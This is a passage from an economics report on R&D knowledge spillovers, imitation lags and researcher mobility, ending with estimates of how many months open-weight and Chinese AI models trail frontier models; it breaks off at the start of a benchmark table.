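Firms took only about three months longer to cite one another's papers than to cite university papers. Adams and colleagues infer that firms did not delay publishing their papers for long. They add that this does not apply to results a firm never publishes, because nobody can cite them and no lag appears in the data.

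The modal lags of 3.3 years for papers and 4.8 years for patents reflect how quickly citations decay as well as how quickly knowledge spreads. The estimated diffusion rate is so small that the modal lag is 1 divided by the rate at which citations decay, so a field where papers go out of date quickly will appear to spread its knowledge quickly. The average lag is about twice the modal lag, so a modeller who used averages would get roughly 6.6 years for papers and 9.6 for patents from the same data.

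Comparing the first two rows of the table reduces this problem. A firm's own researchers hear of its work early but still need time to build on it. Outsiders took 1.6 years longer than insiders to cite a paper and 1.8 years longer to cite a patent. If both groups find the knowledge useful for equally long, the difference is a rough estimate of the insiders' head start. This estimate falls within Caballero and Jaffe's range of one to two years. Part of the head start is the time journals take to review papers, which insiders do not have to wait for.

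Review times also help explain the differences between fields. Among universities, the modal lag was 1.75 years in physics and 4.25 years in computer science, the slowest of the six main fields. The computer science figure reflects the slow journals of the 1980s and 1990s, so it may not apply to AI, where researchers now often post papers online before review.

Distance made little difference to how fast knowledge spread. The average lag was 4.6 years between universities within 50 miles of each other, 4.9 years at 500 miles and 4.7 years at 3,000 miles. A firm's own research mattered somewhat more, which fits the Yale managers' view that imitators need researchers of their own. But the effect was small, with an average lag about 4 per cent shorter for a firm with twice as many papers in a field.

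### A citation dates the next invention, not the copy

Imitation lags are usually shorter than these citation lags. In most industries, the Yale managers expected that copying even a major unpatented product would take no more than three years. The lags differ mainly because a copy does not normally produce a citation. A firm has to invent something new to get a patent, so a citing patent dates from when somebody had understood the earlier invention, gone beyond it and applied for protection.

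Lags counted from grant to grant include the time the patent office takes to process an application. Adams and colleagues describe a study of energy patents by David Popp, who counted from the grant of the cited patent, when its contents became public, to the application for the citing one. He found a modal lag of 2.8 years. Adding the two years that an application usually took gives roughly the five years found in studies that count from grant to grant. Lags add up when knowledge has to pass through several stages. Another study that Adams and colleagues cite found a modal lag of 8.3 years between papers from Californian universities and the patents that cited them.

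A citation lag is therefore a poor substitute for the imitation lag, L. The diffusion rate is better suited to a race model, but it measures how soon inventors learn of an idea. Using it as the imitation hazard, λ, would mean assuming that followers obtain each advance as soon as they hear about it, with no time spent reproducing it.

### Why frontier AI leaves few traces

When a developer keeps a training method secret, rivals have no patent or paper to cite. An employee who changes jobs can carry the method to a rival without leaving a citation, and distillation and the theft of weights don't leave one either. Citations among the papers that developers do publish would mostly measure how fast the least guarded ideas spread.

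Secrecy may also slow the spread of knowledge itself. *Foreign technological entry, intellectual property rights, and technology diffusion* (de Grazia, Herman and Ju, 2024) estimates that when a foreign newcomer obtains its first US patent, US firms and other patent holders become 29.4 per cent more likely to cite its work. Some of that increase may come from more citing rather than more learning, since American lawyers and examiners can find a US patent more easily. But when a developer avoids patents, others also lose the public description that a patent would have given them.

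Timing also makes it harder to use patent citations to measure how AI knowledge spreads. Patents take about two years from application to grant, so a follower could catch up with an AI model before the first patent citing the leader's work came out. And since AI methods go out of date quickly, citations to them would have short lags even if AI firms learned about rivals' work no faster than the chemical and electronics firms of the 1980s did.

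## How large are the spillovers from research and development overall?

Patent citations can be evidence that knowledge passed from one firm to another, but they don't measure its value. Economists estimate the total value of spillovers from a firm's research by comparing what the firm earns from the research with what society as a whole gains.

The private return to research and development is the yearly gain to the firm that pays for it, as a percentage of what it spent. The social return adds everybody else's gains and losses. If a firm spends 100 million on research and earns an extra 10 million a year from then on, its private return is 10 per cent. If other firms and people gain another 30 million a year, the social return is 40 per cent. The gap of 30 percentage points measures the total spillover, which is the net benefit to others that the firm isn't paid for. Economists like this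 measure because they don't have to observe how the benefit reached anyone.

But spillovers in this sense include much more than leakage. A knowledge spillover occurs when rivals learn from the research and improve their own products. Customers gain when a product is worth more to them than its price. Rivals also lose sales to the innovator, which economists call business stealing and count as a negative spillover. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) add the effects on later inventors and the cost of several teams doing the same research. The gap combines all of these effects, with the losses subtracted.

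### Adding up the gains from single innovations

*Social and Private Rates of Return from Industrial Innovations* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1977) estimated the benefits of individual products and processes using demand curves, which show how much people would buy at each price. Suppose an innovation cuts both the cost and the price of a component from 10 to 8, and yearly sales rise from 1,000 to 1,200. Buyers save 2 on each of the 1,000 components they would have bought anyway. They gain about 1 on average on each of the other 200, for which they would have paid between 8 and 10. The total benefit is about 2,200 a year. If the innovator keeps its price above 8, it takes part of the benefit as profit.

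The team also allowed for products that the innovation displaced, research that never reached the market and research by other organisations. Mansfield reports a median social return of 56 per cent and a median private return of 25 per cent across 17 industrial innovations. The National Science Foundation then commissioned two similar studies of 20 innovations each. One found a median social return of 70 per cent and a median private return of 36 per cent, and the other found 99 per cent and 24 per cent respectively.

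The 17 innovations were not a random sample, though most were routine improvements rather than breakthroughs. Jones and Summers warn that case studies rarely cover failures and so may exaggerate the typical return. The medians are also hard to use for measuring leakage. According to a document from the Clinton White House, the social return in these studies includes both imitators' profits and buyers' benefits, and the medians don't separate the two.

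### Separating knowledge from lost customers

A firm's research can help and hurt its rivals at the same time. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the two effects by measuring how close firms are in technology, based on whether they patent in the same fields, and in the product market, based on whether they sell in the same industries. A firm should benefit from research by firms close to it only in technology, and suffer from research by firms close to it only in the product market.

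Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, applied the method to more firms and later years. They compared the share of each firm's patents in each of 426 classes, and scored the closeness of every pair of firms from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical shares). A firm with half its patents in chips and half in displays scores 0.71 with a firm that has all its patents in chips, and both score 0 with a drug company that has no patents in either class. The researchers calculated closeness in the product market the same way, using each firm's sales in 473 industries.

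For each firm, they then added up all other firms' accumulated R&D, giving more weight to closer firms. This produced a technology pool and a product-market pool. They estimated how a firm's sales, market value and patents changed with each pool, after allowing for the firm's own research.

Something that affects every firm in a field could be mistaken for a spillover. If demand for batteries rises, for example, every battery maker may sell more and do more research, even if none has learned from the others. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others. In the update by Lucking and colleagues, this check cut the estimated effect of the technology pool on market value by about two-thirds, but slightly increased the estimated effect on productivity, which is used to calculate the social return.

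The original study covered 705 listed American firms up to 2001 and estimated a social return of 55.0 per cent and a private return of 20.7 per cent. The update covered 1,985 firms, with data up to 2015, and estimated a social return of 57.7 per cent and a private return of 13.6 per cent. Spillovers were about as large at the end of the period as in the 1980s, although some estimates rose temporarily around the dot-com boom.

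By the update's formulas, an extra dollar of R&D brought the firm about 3.5 cents a year in additional output and another 10 cents in sales taken from rivals, which together make up the private return. The 10 cents don't count toward the social return because the rivals lost what the firm gained. Other firms gained about 54 cents from the knowledge. So roughly three-quarters of the private return came from business stealing, if Lucking and colleagues are right to assume that a rival's market value falls half because of lost sales and half because of lower prices. In a race model, the prize for winning may therefore be largely what the loser would otherwise have had.

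These returns are averages that treat all firms as equally large and equally connected, but Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms generate lower social returns because they operate more in technological niches. Other researchers have used similar statistical methods, but according to Jones and Summers, estimates of spillovers between firms vary considerably and are often imprecise, and some studies found little or no benefit from outsiders' research.

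### What the whole economy gains

Jones and Summers avoid tracing spillovers from firm to firm by comparing what a country spends on innovation with how fast it grows. Imagine that the United States stopped all R&D for one year and then resumed exactly the same projects. It would save a year's spending, about 2.7 per cent of national income. But it would reach every later level of income a year late, and so be about 1.8 per cent poorer in each future year. The ratio of benefits to costs is

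(g / r) ÷ (x / y)

where g is the growth rate of income per person, x / y is the share of income spent on innovation, and r is the discount rate, which reduces the value of benefits that arrive later. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, each dollar of R&D produces benefits worth 13.3 dollars today. The matching social rate of return is 67 per cent a year.

This baseline credits all growth to R&D and assumes that the benefits arrive immediately. If they took 20 years to arrive, they would be worth 4.9 dollars per dollar spent. The figure is 4.0 if there is no delay but the cost of all the new equipment and buildings that accompany growth is included. Jones and Summers also consider reasons why the baseline may be too low, such as health gains that national income leaves out. They settle on about 5 dollars as a conservative estimate. These are average returns, and an additional dollar could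 earn less if researchers increasingly duplicate one another's work.

National income combines the gains of innovators, imitators and customers, and business stealing cancels out in the sum. The method therefore captures the total well, including distant benefits that comparisons between firms miss, but it cannot show how much of the total came from rivals learning from one another.

*What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, reports an estimate by the Yale economist William Nordhaus that innovators in the United States after the Second World War kept 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations. The other 97.8 per cent went to everyone else, including competitors. These are shares of the value left after subtracting the cost of innovating, so they aren't directly comparable with the private returns above.

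### Some firms pay for what they learn

The economists Pere Arqué-Castells and Daniel Spulber object that measured spillovers include knowledge that firms pay for through licences, which isn't a spillover. If a chip maker licenses a design that helps it sell more chips, its sales rise with the designer's research, just as they would if it had copied the design for free.

Lucking and colleagues answer that their method can still detect the benefits that firms don't pay for. If a licence costs a firm everything it gains from another firm's research, that research won't raise the firm's market value. The same holds for productivity measured by value added, which is sales minus payments to suppliers, including licensors. But the productivity estimates behind their social return of 57.7 per cent use sales without subtracting licence fees, so the objection applies to that figure.

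The estimates for market value suggest that some of the spillover remains after the correction. The technology pool still had a positive effect on market value, although with the tax check it was significant only at the 10 per cent level. How much remains depends on the share that firms paid for. If they had paid for a quarter of the 54 cents, the gap between the social and private returns would shrink from 44 percentage points to about 31, and if they had paid for half, to about 17.

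### Why the gap is not a leakage rate

Dividing the gap by the social return gives the fraction of the benefit that goes to anyone other than the leader. This fraction is about 0.55 for the medians of Mansfield's 17 innovations, 0.62 for the figures from Bloom and colleagues, 0.76 for those from Lucking and colleagues, and 0.98 for Nordhaus's estimate. These values don't show that rivals get most of the benefit of a leader's research, and they can't be used as the spillover share, β, which measures the effort a rival is spared.

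A hypothetical example shows how different the two can be. A firm spends 100 million developing a machine that does a job factories did by hand. It keeps the design completely secret and rents the machines to 1,000 factories. Each machine saves a factory 60,000 a year in wages and costs the firm 10,000 a year to supply. The firm could charge almost 60,000 a year, but it fears that price would tempt other companies to develop their own machines, so it charges 20,000.

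| Who gains | Per machine, per year | All 1,000 machines | Return on the 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 10,000 | 10 million | 10% |
| Its customers | 40,000 | 40 million | 40% |
| Its rivals | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Society | 50,000 | 50 million | 50% |

The social return is five times the private return, so the gap between them is 0.80 of the social return. Yet β is zero, because a rival that wanted to build the machine would have to do all the research itself. The low price is also realistic, since Mansfield notes that an innovator may keep its price low to discourage entry when its product would be cheap to imitate.

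The gap between social and private returns can also understate how much knowledge leaked. Suppose rivals learn enough from a leader's research to gain 30 million a year, but lose 30 million a year in sales to the leader's new product. If customers gain nothing, the gap is zero despite the large leak.

The gap puts an upper limit, in money, on what rivals gained by learning. When an innovation takes little business from other firms, their gain can't be larger than the whole gap. In the example of the machine, the limit is 40 million a year, although rivals actually learned nothing of value. When an innovation takes a lot of business from rivals, a researcher has to add their losses back first, as Bloom and colleagues' method does. For the listed firms in the update, the limit on leakage from an average dollar of R&D is then about 54 cents a year, shared among all the other firms.

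To turn this into a value of β, we would need to know how many firms contribute to the technology pool. Lucking and colleagues estimate that a firm's sales rise by 0.231 per cent when the pool grows by 1 per cent, and by 0.015 per cent when the firm's own research grows by 1 per cent. The pool therefore has about 15 times the effect. If it consists of 20 firms of equal size and technological closeness, each supplies a twentieth of it, and research by any one of them has about 0.77 times the effect of the firm's own. The original study's estimates were 0.191 and 0.043, a ratio of only about 4.4.

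| Firms sharing the pool | β implied by the original study | β implied by the update |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 3.08 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

With only a handful of competitors, as in a typical race model, the update implies a β of about 3, so a rival would learn three times as much from the leader's research as from its own. With hundreds of firms, β is close to zero. The same data are therefore compatible with almost any β, depending on the number of firms, and even the choice between the two samples changes the answer by a factor of more than three.

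These estimates also don't show when rivals imitated an innovation. Jones and Summers discuss delays, including a median of three years between research and the launch of a product, but this is how long innovators waited for their own research to pay off. Rivals might have learned of the research in a month or a decade, so we can't use the returns to estimate an imitation lag, an imitation hazard or a catch-up rate.

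## How much knowledge moves when researchers change employers?

The returns to research combine the effects of every route by which one firm's work benefits others. Economists can study job changes more directly than most other routes, because people who change jobs often leave a record. Managers in the Yale survey thought that hiring a rival's research staff was about as good a way to learn about its products as reading publications.

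Hiring counts as leakage because the former employer gets nothing for the knowledge its researcher takes to the follower. But the follower has to pay the researcher, sometimes a great deal, and that pay belongs in the imitation cost ratio, c.

### Following inventors from firm to firm

A patent lists its inventors and usually the firm that owns it. If an inventor appears on an IBM patent in 1985 and on an Intel patent in 1988, she probably changed employers in between. Researchers can then check whether Intel cites IBM's work more after she arrives. This method misses anyone who stops patenting, such as a recruit who becomes a manager and teaches the new firm what she knows.

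Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, studied citations to important semiconductor inventions. They found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and that inventors in those regions often moved between local firms. According to a history of Silicon Valley quoted in *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010), average staff turnover in the 1970s exceeded 35 per cent a year in local electronics firms and reached 59 per cent in small ones. But employees of different firms in such a region may also share knowledge in conversation, so comparing regions can't show how much knowledge each move carried.

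Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, followed 28 engineers who had patented for American semiconductor firms and later patented for Korean or Taiwanese ones. The engineers' 82 later patents made 572 citations, and 8.39 per cent of these were to patents owned by the engineer's former employer. The former employer owned only 3.49 per cent of control patents from the same technology class and about the same date, so roughly one citation in twenty reflects the engineer's history with the firm. Some of these may be engineers citing their own earlier patents, which would not show that anyone else at the new firm learned anything.

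### What would the new employer have learned anyway?

A good invention attracts citations and also job offers for its inventor. *Markets for Inventors* (Palomeras and Melero, 2010) found that the quality of inventors' work at IBM was one factor in who moved to another firm. A firm may therefore cite a recruit's earlier patents more than other patents even if it learned nothing by hiring her.

Singh and Agrawal dealt with this by comparing citations before and after the move. They took almost 4,000 patents from the 1980s, each by a single inventor who later changed firms. They paired each one with a control patent from the same technology class and year, whose inventor did not move, and counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent in the pair. The table shows the average number of citations a year per 1,000 patents.

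| | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 14.0 | 39.6 | +25.6 |
| Control patents | 5.1 | 6.1 | +1.0 |
| Difference | 8.9 | 33.5 | +24.6 |

Before the move, the hiring firm was already citing the recruits' patents more often than the controls, by 8.9 citations. That is about a quarter of the 33.5 extra citations seen after the move, and subtracting it leaves 24.6 to credit to hiring. After further adjustments, such as for the age of each patent, Singh and Agrawal put the increase at 28.3 citations, or 202 per cent of the original 14.0. The firm's use of the recruit's earlier inventions therefore roughly tripled, though from a very low level.

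The hiring firms had started to cite the recruits' patents slightly more in the two years before the move, which suggests that something besides the move may also have raised citations. Singh and Agrawal repeated the analysis on the 2,543 patents for which they could find more closely matched controls. The early rise disappeared, and the estimated increase was almost the same, at 29.6 citations. They still don't claim to have fully established cause and effect, because a firm's decision to enter a new field might lead it both to hire a specialist and to start citing her work.

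Almost half of the increase came from the recruit citing her own earlier inventions. Inventors who had never collaborated with her accounted for only about a third. Her role stayed large for years, although Singh and Agrawal had expected it to shrink as colleagues absorbed what she knew.

If the knowledge stays mostly with the recruit, the firm may lose it when she leaves, and she can ask for a high salary to stay. Suppose hiring her spares a follower 10 million of research, and she negotiates 8 million in extra pay. The spillover share, β, reflects the whole 10 million because it measures the effort the follower avoids. But the follower's costs fall by only 2 million, so c hardly changes. A race model that sets c from β alone would greatly underestimate the cost of catching up by hiring.

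### Does the new employer become more productive?

Citations don't show whether the new employer benefited from the knowledge, so economists have also examined firms' productivity, meaning how much they produce with given staff, equipment and materials.

Serafinelli (2019), in *“Good” Firms, Worker Flows, and Local Productivity*, used social security records and company accounts from Italy's Veneto region to study firms that paid unusually high wages for comparable workers. These firms were also more productive. When another firm hired someone who had recently worked at one of them, the hiring firm's productivity rose by 1.8 to 3 per cent. The median hiring firm had 33 employees. For a firm of that size, the gain equals the output of roughly 0.6 to 1 extra average employees, on top of the recruit's own work.

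A firm that is already improving may attract good people more easily, which would make hiring look more useful than it is. Serafinelli therefore used job cuts at highly productive local firms as a kind of natural experiment. After such cuts, nearby firms in the same industry can hire experienced people who are looking for work because they lost their jobs, not because they spotted a rising company. Hiring them still had a positive and statistically significant effect. The test could mislead if customers switched from the shrinking firm to its neighbours, but Serafinelli checked for such shifts in local demand and found reassuring results.

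*Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility* (Stoyanov and Zubanov, 2012) found that Danish manufacturers became more productive in the year after they hired from more productive firms. The gain was equivalent to 0.35 per cent a year for an average firm and lasted for several years. It was larger when the recruits were more educated or skilled, or had spent longer at their previous employer. A World Bank blog post about the research, *The impact of hiring workers from more productive firms*, adds that hiring from less productive firms had no effect.

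In Germany, by contrast, productivity seemed to rise after workplaces hired from lower-paying ones. *The productivity effects of worker mobility between heterogeneous firms*, which ranked workplaces by median wage, explains this by suggesting that the people who left the lower-paying workplaces were better than average and had to move to advance their careers. The effect came mainly from recruits who had spent only a short time at their previous employer, so they probably brought ability rather than that employer's secrets. The Italian and Danish gains could also partly reflect recruits' ability, although Serafinelli allowed for differences in ability and still found an effect.

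Even where hiring clearly helps firms learn from each other, it may account for only a small part of what they gain. Serafinelli estimated that job changes explain about 10 per cent of the productivity that existing firms gain when highly productive firms open in their area. He thinks the rest probably comes from other contact between firms and from better access to specialised suppliers. His evidence comes mostly from traditional manufacturing, and he warns that it is less relevant to places like Silicon Valley.

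### Newcomers learn more than close rivals

*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) found that engineers who left American firms for foreign ones were more likely to transfer knowledge if the new employer was less tied to its own past technology, if their expertise was far from what the new employer already knew, and if they worked outside its core business. A developer entering a field should therefore gain more from a hire than would a close rival whose staff already work on the same problems.

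Samsung was a newcomer of this kind when it entered the market for advanced memory chips in 1983. It opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley and recruited engineers from companies such as IBM and Intel, many of them Korean. According to Song and colleagues, some Korean firms paid such recruits three or four times as much as their own chief executives. American and Japanese competitors predicted that Samsung would need more than three years to produce a 64K memory chip. The new laboratory helped Samsung master a licensed design and the production process in six months. Ten months later, the laboratory had its own design for the next generation of chips.

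An internal Samsung document lists the company's 36 development team leaders in 1989. Twelve had earned graduate degrees in the United States and then worked for American companies. Another 14 had studied at American universities but hadn't worked for a company there. So the larger group brought back what they had learned at universities, which isn't leakage from a competitor.

Samsung also bought licences, got help from equipment makers and spent heavily on its own research (12.6 per cent of sales in 1987). The case shows that a well-funded newcomer can catch up quickly if it hires experienced people, but we can't tell how much slower Samsung would have been without them.

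### Can a leader stop its researchers from leaving?

A leader may try to limit this leakage with a non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to join a competitor for some time after leaving. States differ in whether they enforce these agreements, and a change in a state's rules gives researchers a natural experiment, because it affects how easily people can move but is unrelated to the quality of any one inventor's ideas. Singh and Agrawal cite three studies of non-compete agreements that support the view that free movement between firms speeds up the spread of technology. Such evidence can show what happens when fewer people move, but a race model also needs an estimate of how much knowledge each of them would have carried.

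Companies can also sue departing employees. In Silicon Valley, early attempts were slow or inconclusive, and most firms came to accept high turnover as part of doing business. One reason such suits are difficult, which the economist Kenneth Arrow had pointed out in 1962, is that it is very hard to define a piece of information sharply enough to tell it apart from similar ones. A court in a trade secret dispute decides whether someone took a particular secret, not how many months of work it saved. The company that sues also has an interest in making its loss look large.

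When Hyundai tried to hire two key engineers from Samsung, a rival Korean chip maker, Samsung's chairman asked the President of Korea to step in, and the President made both engineers return. Some junior engineers who had worked on Samsung's most advanced technology still left for Hyundai and LG, and they led the spread of that technology within Korea.

### AI researchers move both ways

Job changes may matter more in AI than they did in these industries, because leading AI developers share so little about their methods, as *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* observed.

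But the leaders can afford to outbid their followers. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. After allowing for lower prices in China, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Epoch AI guesses that this partly explains why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. These are rough figures for early-career staff, and the gap may be much larger for the few senior people who know a whole training method.

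Samsung, by contrast, was a follower that outbid the leaders. The flow of people can also change direction within a decade or two. In the 1980s, about 10 per cent of Taiwanese engineers who studied in the United States went home, but by 1998 more than 30 per cent did. By then Taiwan had built a chip industry that could use their skills and a science park with bilingual schools for their children. A model that covers more than a few years should therefore not assume that Chinese researchers will keep staying in the United States at the present rate.

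Researchers also move between Western developers. Epoch AI points out that some people have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French company with much less computing power, but others have gone from smaller developers to larger ones. It concludes that these moves don't favour the followers much.

That conclusion may be too strong if the Danish results apply to AI. Danish firms gained from hiring people from more productive firms and gained nothing from hiring people from less productive ones. If AI developers are similar, a follower that swaps ten researchers with a leader will gain more than the leader does, because its new staff know methods it lacks. The German results are a reason to doubt this, as is the fact that small AI developers sometimes invent methods the leaders want.

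Meta's hiring of a large number of researchers for its new Superintelligence Labs is a possible test of how much knowledge moves with researchers. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought it was still too early to judge the result. Even if Meta produced an excellent model, it would be hard to tell why. The recruits might have brought rivals' methods with them, or they might just be very good researchers, and extra computing power would have helped Meta whoever it hired.

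### From job changes to a leakage value

A rough calculation shows how a mobility estimate could enter a race model. Suppose that citations are proportional to what a follower learns, and that the follower hires a fraction h of the leader's researchers. By Singh and Agrawal's estimate, its use of the recruits' earlier work rises by 202 per cent. If its use of everyone else's work stays the same, its total use of the leader's work is multiplied by

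1 + 2.02h

If β was 0.20 before the hiring, ordinary turnover, with the follower hiring 5 per cent of the leader's researchers, would raise it only to 0.22. A mass departure, with the follower hiring 30 per cent, would raise it to 0.32.

These values are probably too low for AI. The calculation assumes that recruits bring only their own inventions, but Singh and Agrawal expected inventors to carry knowledge of their colleagues' work too, so they avoided using patents from the same firm as controls. A senior AI researcher may know how an entire training run worked, including the parts that other people designed. But she stops learning the leader's secrets when she leaves, so the benefit fades as methods go out of date unless the follower keeps hiring.

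The calculation also needs a starting value for β, because mobility studies measure only how much hiring adds to what a firm was already learning. No study of AI yet provides h or a figure to replace the 202 per cent. Public career profiles could show how many researchers moved from one developer to another, which would give h. Estimating the other figure would require knowing which unpublished methods each recruit brought and how soon the new employer would have found them anyway. Only the companies have that information, and a developer that has hired a rival's staff has good legal reasons not to share it.

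## How far behind the leading AI models are the followers?

Outsiders can measure how long a follower takes to catch up, because they can test most models themselves and the release dates are public. In most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones, although individual figures range from about two months to ten.

Most of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI points out that the gap between open and closed models closely resembles the gap between China and the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the leading American ones are closed.

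### Two dates and a subtraction

The basic way to measure the lag is to choose a test score, find the first leading model and the first follower to reach it, and subtract the earlier release date from the later one. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. R1 matched o1-preview's scores on several benchmarks, so the lag on those benchmarks was 4.3 months.

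Other tests give longer lags behind the same leader. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, combined several reasoning benchmarks into one score. R1 began 12.1 points short, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. On WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks in machine learning, open models had still not caught up after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

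The lag also depends on which score the researcher picks, because each new model passes many levels at once. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scores 151.6 on the ECI by Epoch AI's figures, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). The lag is 8.4 months if measured from the release of GPT-5, but only 5 months if measured from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first model to exceed Kimi K2.6's own score. If the scores are too uncertain to separate Kimi K2.6 from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which are two or three points higher, the lag is just 2.5 months, measured from the release of the first clearly better models.

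The backward-looking lag is the time since the leaders reached the level of today's best follower, while the forward-looking lag is the time followers will need to match today's best leader. People planning for the future usually want the forward-looking lag, but they can't calculate it until a follower reaches that level.

Until then, an average of completed lags makes followers look faster than they are. Suppose leaders reach a new level every month, and followers match half of the levels after 3 months and the other half after 12. Of the levels that leaders reached six months ago, followers have so far matched only those that take 3 months, so the completed lags average 3 months when the true average is 7.5. A researcher can avoid this error by grouping lags by the date when the follower matched the level. The levels matched this month then include some that leaders reached 3 months ago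 and some that they reached 12 months ago.

Gaps often stay open for a long time. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed the ECI score of OpenAI's o3, which was already eight months old. To account for this, Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day by taking the best follower model on that day and counting back to the last date when the leading models were no better. The lag therefore grows by a day every day until a better follower comes out. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

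### The published lags

Two government bodies also test how far behind the followers are. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrates on cyberattacks, because defenders can use the lag to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the results. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests a wider range of skills. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI test.

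*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), an independent analysis, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Another independent analysis recorded when open and closed models first crossed a series of score thresholds on 17 benchmarks. The most recent figure in the table, for October 2026, comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

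| Source and date | What it compares | How it counts | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight model and best model overall, since 2023 | ECI; a difference that is not statistically significant counts as a match | 3 months in the headline, 3.5 in the method notes (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3); 7 points |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American model, since 2023 | ECI, day by day; a score within 1 point counts as a match | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
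| Digital Watch, on a CAISI test of April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | CAISI's combined score | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed model, January to May 2026 | ECI, day by day, with a generous rule for ties | 4 months; 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | First model of each kind to cross each threshold | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
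| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Open-weight models that beat all earlier ones | Artificial Analysis index, on the day of release | About 2 to 3.5 months, down from a peak of 9.8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | Closest earlier model | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, against closed models | Closest earlier model on cyber tests | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
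| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | First closed model of an "era" and first open-weight model to match it | Combined score on benchmarks of that era | 8.5 months for reasoning; 4.8 and 6 for agents |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | A version of the ECI for cyber skills | 6–7 months |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. It did not express this result in months, but the lag in each case is the time between the two models' release dates.

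Epoch AI found that open-weight models are 3 months behind the leading models on average and Chinese models 7 months, a surprisingly large difference given how much the two groups overlap. Part of the difference comes from Meta, an American company that used to release the best open-weight models. In 2024 its Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini, which reduced the average lag for open-weight models but not for Chinese ones. The two studies also have different rules for what counts as a match.

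### How 8 points can take four months or six

Epoch AI sets the ECI's arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the recent rate at about 15 points a year.

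At 15 points a year, the leaders would gain 8 points in 6.4 months, and at 14 points a year, in 6.9 months. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 8.5 months apart. So the 8 points seems inconsistent with the reported lag of four months.

The four-month lag is shorter than the gap in points and the growth rate imply because of how Epoch AI treats ties. An ECI score is an estimate, so Epoch AI draws many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates every model's score from each sample. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 per cent of these samples, so it can count as level even when it is probably behind. The gap in points is one score minus the other, with no such allowance. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the lag rose from four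 months to six, close to what the growth rate implies. A small difference is unsurprising because the best score rises in jumps as companies release new models.

A race model that combined a gap of 8 points with a lag of four months would imply that the leaders improve by 24 points a year, far faster than they have. The six-month figure is consistent with the 8-point gap and closer to the definition of L, which ends when the follower reaches the leader's level.

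Point gaps from different editions of the index can't be reliably compared either. In October 2025, Epoch AI said the 7-point gap was similar to the difference between o3 and GPT-5. By May 2026 it had revised o3's score upwards, and those two models were only 2.7 points apart. The apparent rise from 7 points to 8 is therefore weak evidence that the gap grew.

A month of lag also means a larger gap when the leaders improve faster. A gap of 8 points would be 16 months at the old rate of 6 points a year, but only about 7 months at the current rate. Followers can therefore seem to catch up, when lag is measured in months, just because the leaders have sped up. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point about Moonshot's next model in *On Kimi K3*. His median guess is that Kimi K3 is six months behind the leaders, less than before, but he adds that "the months are denser now".

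### Followers do worse on unfamiliar tests

The questions in a public benchmark may end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. Developers can also train on tasks that closely resemble the test. In either case, the model's score rises more than its general ability.

CAISI ran the same models on public benchmarks and on PortBench, its own unpublished test, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language.

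| Benchmark | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
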